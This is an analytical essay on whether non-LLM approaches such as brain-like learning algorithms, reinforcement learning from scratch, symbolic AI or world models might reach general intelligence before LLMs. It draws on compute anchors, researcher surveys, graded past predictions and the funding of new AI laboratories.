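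Even these figures overstate the chance of a general non-LLM system. A breakthrough as big as the transformer might not be enough, since the transformer hasn't been so far, and it might also start from internet text, as LLMs do. If, for illustration, one such breakthrough in three leads to general ability and half of those do so without language pretraining, then with a five-year delay the chance that the next one yields a general non-LLM system within 20 years is 63% divided by six, or about 10%. Nobody has good evidence for the two fractions, and they affect the result more than anything in the rule.

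### How much computation a brain uses

The timing also depends on whether anyone could afford to train a general system if they knew how. Forecasters measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a research and grant-making organisation, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that $10^{15}$ operations a second are probably enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He put the probability that the task needs more than $10^{21}$ a second at under 10%.

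Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used estimates of this kind to forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, would become affordable. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so a brain growing to adulthood performs roughly

$$10^{15}\times10^{9}=10^{24}$$

operations. That would have cost about \$10 million in 2019. In 2025 a commenter under an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes put a lifetime at about $3\times10^{23}$ operations and its price at roughly \$200,000, and expected the price to drop to about \$30,000 within five years. At the commenter's prices, Cotra's $10^{24}$ would cost about \$670,000, a fifteenth of what it cost in 2019. Thousands of organisations could afford that.

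Cotra didn't take the figure at face value. She multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, and then ruled out the very low values. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, summarises where this and her other estimates, the "anchors", ended up:

| Anchor | Training has to match | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
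| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | A brain-sized network learning as networks did in 2020 | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with slower feedback | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Genome | A brain-sized network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
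| Evolution | All the nervous systems in our evolutionary history | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the estimates are too low.

The first and last rows matter most for learning from scratch. For the last row, Cotra assumed about $10^{21}$ animals alive at any time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm, over about $10^{16}$ seconds. At the commenter's prices, this would cost about \$$7\times10^{22}$, hundreds of millions of times the world's yearly output. If prices kept dropping as quickly as the commenter expected, it would take a little over 70 years before \$100 billion could buy that much computation. Under the lifetime estimate, the necessary computation is already affordable, at about \$7 billion even after the adjustment to $10^{28}$.

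Which row applies depends on how much of what evolution produced the designers can build in. The evolution anchor roughly applies to an agent that has to discover how to build a brain from nothing, and no approach that requires this will produce general intelligence in the next few decades. The lifetime anchor applies to an agent that starts with a learning algorithm as good as a newborn's. Agents that learn video games from scratch fall somewhere in between, because their designers give them a learning rule but none of a person's knowledge about objects.

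Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, considers the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning improves much faster than random mutation and selection do. That seems right, since each training step adjusts every parameter in a useful direction, while evolution depends mostly on lucky changes. But the estimate omits the computation needed to simulate an environment for all those animals. Both points make it a poor guide to the actual figure, but the distinction between learning within a lifetime and finding a system that can learn still holds.

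Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because well-funded companies could already have afforded that much computation. Google DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, with about $10^{23}$ operations by 2019, and nobody had produced anything transformative with ten times as much. Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, answers that people can't run an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He also thinks the factor of 1,000 counts human inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's estimate already translates what neurons do into operations on computer chips.

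Byrnes expects a computer to need far less computation to do what a brain does than to simulate one. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons only produce a steady rhythm. Simulating every neuron and connection takes a lot of computation, but a programmer who knows what the circuit is for can replace it with a single line, $y=\sin(\omega t+\varphi)$. The argument is good for circuits people understand, but they don't understand most of the brain, and some of its apparently needless detail may turn out to be necessary.

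The record since 2020 fits Byrnes's answer but doesn't prove it. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ operations to train, some 20 times the raw lifetime estimate, and learned far less efficiently than a child. Brain-level computation is therefore not enough with today's methods. Either an algorithm is missing or the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith thought.

### Why the estimates give no date

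Cotra's overall forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains why that now looks late. Cotra assumed that effective computation, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in the efficiency of algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. Cotra had based the 30% figure largely on one study of image recognition and had said she spent the least time on it. Effective computation would take 22 years to grow a trillionfold at the assumed rate and 12 at the actual rate.

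Critics are right that the method is imprecise. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) reports that different reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. This matters less for LLMs, because growth of 10.7-fold a year covers a thousandfold difference in about three years. An approach that doesn't exist has no growth curve, so the same error can't be converted into years. The anchors are therefore useful for showing that computing power need not delay a brain-like algorithm, but they barely help predict when someone will find one.

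### Byrnes's case for a brain-like algorithm

Byrnes has the most developed argument that a far more efficient approach is waiting to be found. In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), he argues roughly as follows:

- People invented farming, science and rockets without outside help, so some learning algorithm can do this.
- The human cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm repeated across its surface, and it starts out random.
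- The design has to fit in the genome, about 25,000 genes that also have to describe the rest of the body. It also changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.
- So the algorithm is fairly simple, and LLMs don't have it, because they get most of their ability from imitating human text.
- So somebody will eventually find it, and it will need shockingly little computation.

By "little" Byrnes means about a thousandth of the computation developers used to train LLMs in 2022. For GPT-4, that would be $2\times10^{22}$ operations, or about \$13,000 at the commenter's prices. Byrnes expects a single gaming graphics card to be enough to train such a system from scratch and run it at human speed. He calls the result brain-like AGI and would much rather nobody built it soon, because he expects it to be dangerous. He guesses, with many disclaimers, that it will arrive in 5 to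 25 years.

The first premise shows that general intelligence doesn't require tens of thousands of lifetimes of text, which is more than any theorem or game-playing agent shows. But it doesn't show how long it would take to build a system that learns from less. Birds showed that flight was possible, and people still took thousands of years to achieve it.

The genome's small size is weaker evidence that people will find the algorithm. A short description can be very hard to discover, as the explosion of candidates in program search shows. Neuroscientists can study a working brain, which evolution couldn't, but Byrnes himself says that dozens of theories about the layers of the cortex contradict one another. The brain may also be more complex than the genome's size suggests, since some of its machinery may develop only in a body growing up in a particular environment.

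Memory is another problem for the single graphics card. A human brain has around 100 trillion connections. If each one needed a one-byte parameter, a model would fill more than 3,000 cards with 32 billion bytes of memory each. Byrnes would presumably say, as he does about the rhythm circuit, that a good implementation needs far fewer parameters than the brain has connections. Nobody can check this until the algorithm exists.

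### Objections and replies

An obvious objection is that someone would already have found an algorithm worth trillions of dollars. Byrnes concedes that such discoveries are rare, but he points to simple ideas that people overlooked for years, such as wheels on suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat in 2025. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unsolved despite a \$1 million prize. Wheels on suitcases are a poor comparison, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them. The Riemann hypothesis was a better one when he wrote. It went unsolved from 1859 until November 2026, which supports his claim that a solution can exist for a long time before anybody finds it. But the proof is 17 million lines long, which hardly suggests that overlooked ideas are usually simple, even allowing for the fact that computer-checked proofs are longer than ordinary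 ones.

A commenter under Byrnes's essay makes a stronger version of the objection. Before anyone has the complete algorithm, the commenter argues, people will have weaker, less efficient versions that they will probably combine with LLMs, so the new approach will blend into the existing trend. Byrnes replies that a better heat shield for a rocket does nothing for an aeroplane, so parts of the new approach could look useless until the whole is nearly finished. The history of RL mostly supports the commenter. Developers combined RL methods from games with LLM training as soon as LLMs were good enough to benefit.

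Other critics point out that several designs meant to replace the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. This is good evidence that a network's exact design matters little when networks learn in the same way from the same text. It is much weaker evidence about a system that learns by a different method, which is what Byrnes has in mind.

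The objection most relevant to timing is that people expect general intelligence soon mainly because of LLMs. Without LLMs, the objection goes, we are left with neuroscience, an old field that hasn't found the brain's algorithm and shows no sign of finding it in the next ten years. The commenter with the \$200,000 estimate replies that past failure is a poor guide because researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments on the scale of a human lifetime. This is fair, but cheaper experiments help only researchers who have ideas to test, and the same commenter doesn't think the point justifies more than about a 25% chance within ten years.

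Byrnes revised part of his case in early 2026. He stopped saying that LLMs would plateau, because they keep improving in many ways, and said instead that they would never match people at building new concepts on top of one another for years. He imagines LLMs spending centuries in a sealed data centre, developing new fields of knowledge, and thinks their notes would eventually become too large to use unless their weights changed as well. The LLMs that mastered ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games kept everything they needed in notes and memory, but those games last minutes, and his claim about longer periods remains untested.

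### How fast a newcomer could catch up

LLMs owe much of their success to a long series of improvements, and a new approach might need an equally long series. By one estimate, algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three more recent estimates, in which the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year. A new approach that started 22,000 times less efficient than LLMs were in 2023, and improved threefold a year, would take about nine years to reach that level, by which time LLMs would have improved further.

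In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain by removing key inventions from small models one at a time, but could account for less than a tenfold gain. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same group, attributes most of the improvement to ideas whose advantage grows with the amount of computing, so an idea that barely helps a small model may help a large one much more.

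If progress depended more on computing power than on thousands of separate tricks, a new approach could catch up quickly once it had a large budget. But laboratories use small experiments to decide which ideas get large budgets, and those experiments can miss the ideas that matter. This may have held back the transformer's rivals, as well as RL agents trained from scratch, whose larger networks often did worse until researchers changed the training.

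In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the long tail of improvements comes from LLMs' reliance on huge amounts of data and computing, so a brain-like algorithm wouldn't need one. He expects 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive results and superhuman ability, taking at most about two years. He compares this to AlphaZero, which took work to reach the level of a skilled human but little more to surpass it.

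Byrnes's earlier estimate was slower. In 2021 he counted seven years from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that made deep learning famous in 2012, to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion parameters. He guessed that a new approach would take three to six years, because chips, tools and trained people already exist, and less than ten years in total including training runs. A run of $10^{24}$ operations could take about 140 days if it were divided among chips as efficiently as AlphaStar's training was. The 2021 estimate seems safer, since it is based on how long deep learning took. A brain-like system would need material to learn from, unlike AlphaZero, which generated its own training games. Byrnes suggests videos, books and virtual worlds. A lifetime's worth of those is tiny by the standards of LLM training, so such a system would still count as non-LLM AI.

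### LLMs as inventors and rivals

If LLMs become good enough researchers, they may discover the approach that replaces them, though Byrnes doubts it. He compares LLMs to other useful research tools, such as search engines and programming libraries, and doesn't expect them to become independent researchers. He adds that it wouldn't matter much to him who made the discovery, because he worries about the world that follows it.

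His doubts looked stronger in 2025 than they do now. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecast that by the end of that year AI systems would succeed half the time at software tasks that would take people years, as long as the results were easy to check and the task needed few new ideas. It forecast a 90% success rate only for tasks that would take people hours or days. Finding a new learning algorithm needs new ideas, so it falls outside the forecast, but much of the work involved falls within it, such as writing an experiment, running it and comparing scores. The mathematical results of 2026 show that LLMs can also contribute ideas, at least where a checker catches the mistakes. Researchers can partly check a learning algorithm by training a small model with it and testing the result, but Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that this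 test would sometimes reject the right algorithm.

Help from LLMs would shorten the wait for a new approach without making that approach more likely to come first, because an LLM able to invent a better way of learning would probably be close to general ability itself. If LLMs reach general intelligence in ten years and a new approach takes five years to mature, the new approach would have to arrive within the first five years to come first. The rule for a transformer-sized breakthrough gives that a 36% chance. The chance is zero if LLMs need only five years and 63% if they need 20. The nonzero chances would be lower after accounting for the fraction of breakthroughs that lead to general ability without language pretraining.

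Even if LLMs became general first, a system trained from scratch could still do so later, and general LLMs might make it much easier to build. Developers would then need a reason to pay for it. A training cost of \$13,000 would be reason enough, but a system that only matched LLMs at a similar price would probably remain a research project.

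## What researchers predict and where they put their effort

Another way to judge the alternatives to LLMs is to ask researchers what they expect. Researchers know the obstacles well, but survey results depend on who responds and how the questions are worded. Researchers have also been wrong about LLMs recently, mostly by underestimating them.

### What surveys asked

LLM sceptics often cite a survey in the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's March 2025 report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in companies, and about a fifth were students. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

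The survey question covered all current AI approaches, but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the 76% as a verdict on LLMs. A respondent could answer "unlikely" while expecting LLMs to succeed once they had a better memory, or while thinking today's RL and symbolic methods as hopeless as LLMs. The result shows that most respondents didn't think scale was enough, but it doesn't show what they thought was missing.

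Another part of the survey did cover methods. Slightly over 55% of respondents, or about 260 people, chose to answer questions on reasoning. Asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% of them said half or more. That is about 160 people, or a third of everyone who took the survey. It's hard to know what "half" means here, since an LLM that runs Python could count as mostly neural or as half symbolic. Many respondents probably had something looser than logic in mind, since only 23.7% said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning.

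The respondents also had reasons to lean this way. Most said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, and few academics have the computing power to train the largest models. Francesca Rossi, who led the study as the society's president, works at IBM, which is developing systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. In Brodsky's *Beyond big models*, published by IBM, Rossi argues for such systems and points out that models able to solve olympiad problems still failed at simple arithmetic. The respondents may still be right, but a survey of LLM developers might well have produced different results.

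An older survey shows how badly researchers can misjudge methods. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) is a reissue of a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. Respondents chose the approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI, and could pick several. Cognitive science came first with 47.9%, followed by integrated cognitive architectures, the family that includes Soar, with 42.0%. Neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%, though those three are most of what goes into an LLM. RL wasn't on the list. Answers also varied between groups. Copying a whole brain in software was chosen by 46% of the people from a conference on general AI, but by none of the field's most cited researchers.

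More recent surveys focus mainly on dates. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces a panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) who answer regular surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected it by 2050. These answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

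An expert who answers 2050 may think that LLMs will take that long, or that they will fail and something else will work by then, so the date is almost no evidence of which method the expert has in mind. The experts also seem to expect slow progress. They forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

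### What the leading sceptics say now

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Among the doubters it describes, some expect that specific additions, such as a better way to combine symbols with neural networks, will be enough. Others think the missing pieces need conceptual advances that current systems can't reliably make, so people will have to make them first.

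Yann LeCun, one of the firmest doubters of LLMs, called the expectation that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" in a lecture at Brown University on April 1, 2026 (*In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His reason was that almost no AI agents could predict the results of their own actions, which he thinks requires a world model trained on video and other noisy data. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra was writing programs that predicted what would happen next in the games of ARC-AGI-3. This seriously undermines his claim as he put it, though a grid of coloured cells is far simpler than the physical world he had in mind. He was modest about his own approach, saying that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path.

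Richard Sutton estimates that LLMs cover about a quarter of intelligence, but he gives no date or probability for achieving the rest. When he founded Oak Lab, he wrote that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas", as quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Most modern RL agents also use deep learning, including those that mastered Go and found diamonds in Minecraft. So Sutton thinks today's RL needs replacing along with LLMs, and he isn't predicting that it will overtake them.

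When David Silver announced his company's funding in April, he wrote that "other forms of AI will succeed in my absence", naming language and code among them, according to Transformer. He wants to find out how far learning from experience alone can go, and his project doesn't depend on LLMs failing.

Demis Hassabis is the only one of this group to give a probability. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, which leaves about even odds that existing techniques will be enough, with some innovation along the way. Even if ideas are missing, someone at Google DeepMind might find them and build them into an LLM, so any chance his estimate implies for a non-LLM system is far below 50%.

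François Chollet's best-known verdict dates from 2024, when he said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" because it had drawn the industry towards LLMs. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the quote as recently as October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. But in 2025 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five. LLMs have since mastered three generations of the puzzles he created partly to expose their limits.

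In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthroughs that AI made a year later. Gary Marcus, who credits symbolic tools for much of LLMs' recent progress, called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

### How past predictions turned out

The founders of symbolic AI made bold predictions, several of which are listed with dates in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which didn't happen until 1997.

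Predictions about LLMs are more recent and have missed in both directions:

| Prediction | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't solve a maths problem of Millennium Prize rank until about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | December 2024 | It solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis in November |
| LLMs may be the wrong tool for forecasting social and political events (Robert de Neufville) | August 2025 | AI agents held five of the top ten places in a leading forecasting contest a year later |
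| AI will score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Benjamin Todd) | August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic will together earn \$90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | 2025 | \$100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk) | 2024 | It wasn't |
| AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 (Sam Altman) | January 2025 | Not to any great extent that year |
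| AGI could come as early as 2026 (Dario Amodei) | By March 2025 | No system meets a demanding definition in December 2026 |

Todd, a writer on AI who scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen. The survey's median forecast for when AI would solve a major mathematical problem was 2054, about 28 years too late. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but had given it only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

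One of Todd's explanations is that people extrapolate benchmark scores by adding when they should multiply. A rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. After the first rise, someone who adds another two points expects 6% next, while someone who doubles expects 8%, then 16%, then 32%. The best result on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which is roughly four doublings.

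Forecasters were asked whether AI would help solve a major open problem in mathematics by 2027 or 2030. Most of those who gave high probabilities thought that incremental improvements to LLMs would be enough, especially with proof checkers and human help, while those who gave low ones often argued that LLMs fundamentally couldn't do it. It happened much as the first group described. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) withdrew a similar doubt from a year earlier, that LLMs were poor at insights near the edge of human knowledge, because the mathematical results had shown otherwise.

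Optimists have also made wrong predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included predictions by Musk and Altman, and Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The ledger picks the most prominent predictions, which are presumably less careful than average. Fortune (2025) notes that company leaders' forecasts help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computers and energy.

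The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a better test because it made many specific predictions. In it, AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd's estimate is 70% to 90%. These estimates are close to the predicted pace, which many readers had thought wildly aggressive. But nearly all the predictions that anyone can grade so far come before the scenario's big claims.

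These records support the fairly narrow conclusion that people who expected LLMs to stall on measurable tasks were wrong about 2025 and 2026. Todd agrees that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth by now. The biggest surprises came in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so developers can train by reward. Predictions about other kinds of work might hold up better.

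No one can now test whether scaling alone would be enough, because every leading developer has added reinforcement learning, tools and memory. The 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey who doubted scaling could be right about it and still have given a poor forecast of what LLMs can do. Recent progress doesn't confirm the optimists' view that scaling would suffice either, since part of that progress came from reinforcement learning.

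Researchers still warn that progress could stall. On November 10 Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, described a new edition of Stanford's study of AI, which concluded that scaling was hitting limits. By the end of the month AI had produced a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a 16-year-old had settled open questions in combinatorics with an AI system run from a laptop. These results seem to count against the study's conclusion, but they don't show that the next increase in scale will help as much as the last. The supply of text also limits scaling. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an estimate that LLMs will have used up the stock of high-quality public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Models can generate new data by practicing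 on problems with checkable answers, so the shortage should matter most where answers can't be checked.

None of these records contains a recent prediction that RL or symbolic AI will overtake LLMs by a particular year. The dated predictions come from the symbolic era, including Lenat's forecasts for Cyc, and they failed. Today's advocates are sensibly more careful, but as a result nothing they have said could be proved wrong before about 2031.

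### The new laboratories

Several advocates have founded companies to build what they believe in:

| Company | Method | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | RL from the agent's own experience, without imitating human data | \$1.1 billion, April 2026 |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models that predict a compressed description of what comes next | Over \$1 billion, 2026 |
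| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World models that generate scenes | \$1 billion, 2026 |
| Odyssey | World models that generate interactive video | \$310 million, 2026 |
| Keen Technologies (John Carmack) | RL | \$20 million, 2022 |
| Unreasonable Labs (Yuan Cao) | An LLM joined to symbolic procedures | \$13.5 million, March 2026 |

Ineffable raised the largest seed round ever in Europe, which valued the company at \$5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”*. Four of the six people who joined as cofounders by September came from Google DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led the RL work on AlphaStar and the search that discovered the DiscoRL learning rule, and will run RL at Ineffable. The company has no product and probably won't have one for some time.

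AMI Labs is also at an early stage. The best evidence for LeCun's method comes from his time at Meta, where a robot using a model called V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, told Transformer that today's general world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which would put them about where language models were in 2019. World models need far more video of people doing ordinary things, which is harder to find than text, so start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras.

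Oak Lab, which Sutton and Khurram Javed founded after leaving Keen, has a working algorithm called NetworkIDBD. The lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Keen's work has been more practical. In 2025 Carmack showed a robot that learns to play Atari on a real console by watching the screen and moving a joystick. The game doesn't pause while the robot computes its next move.

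Chollet started Ndea in January 2025 with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. Ndea's approach is to use a neural network to guide a search over programs, as in DreamCoder. Of all the companies here, it is the closest to pure symbolic AI.

Unreasonable Labs has the most concrete demonstration, though it may also be the least convincing. An engineer asked its system for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The company says the system came up with a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing, and that the design worked. A writer and editor at the publication Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and thought its design looked similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so either system may have drawn on those. To show that the symbolic part of its system helped, the company would need to run its LLM on the problem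 without that part.

### How much the money shows

The six companies in the table have raised about \$3.4 billion in total. Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, takes in that much in less than four days, based on the quarterly revenue of more than \$96 billion reported in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Some of Nvidia's chips are used for work other than LLMs, including these companies' own, but a fairer comparison would still show a large gap. Live Science put venture capital for generative AI at \$56 billion in 2024 alone, before the largest rounds. Funding is also uneven among the alternatives. Ineffable raised about 80 times as much as Unreasonable Labs, whose system includes an LLM.

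Investors can back a project they expect to fail. Suppose that a company which built superintelligence would be worth \$1 trillion. Ignoring the long wait and later sales of shares, an investor who buys a stake in Ineffable at a \$5 billion valuation breaks even on average if the chance of success is only 0.5%. A team from DeepMind is also worth something to a buyer even if its main idea doesn't work. Fashion plays a part too. In March, AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding". The same reasoning applies to LLM companies, so the much larger sums invested in them aren't proof that LLMs will become general. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue is evidence that people find the models useful now, even though AI as a whole "is not yet paying its way", according to Stanford's study.

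It is plausible that world models lag behind large language models only because so few people have worked on them. They may be where GPT-2 was before a hundredfold increase in size produced GPT-3. Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for RL, since DeepMind built much of its early research around it and Google gave its agents huge amounts of computing power. It is also less convincing for symbolic AI, which was the dominant approach for decades and received some 2,000 person-years of work on Cyc alone.

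Companies invest in whatever works best, which makes it work better, and the gap then looks like proof that the other approaches are worse. Outsiders can't easily break this cycle, but research inside the LLM companies partly addresses it. Google DeepMind and Microsoft are building world models, and OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. Those teams can try an alternative with far more computing power than a start-up has, though they will probably judge it by how much it improves an LLM.

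Ineffable now has enough money for a serious attempt at RL from scratch on a scale nobody has tried. At the 2025 computing price used to estimate the cost of a human lifetime of learning, its \$1.1 billion would buy about $1.7\times10^{27}$ operations, more than 80 times what GPT-4 took to train, and even a small part of that would be enough. Oak Lab needs less money, because a system that learns as efficiently as Sutton hopes should show its advantage on cheap hardware. Byrnes's brain-like algorithm, if it exists, would run on a single graphics card. A shortage of people may explain slow progress on approaches like these, since someone has to think of the idea, but a shortage of money explains much less.
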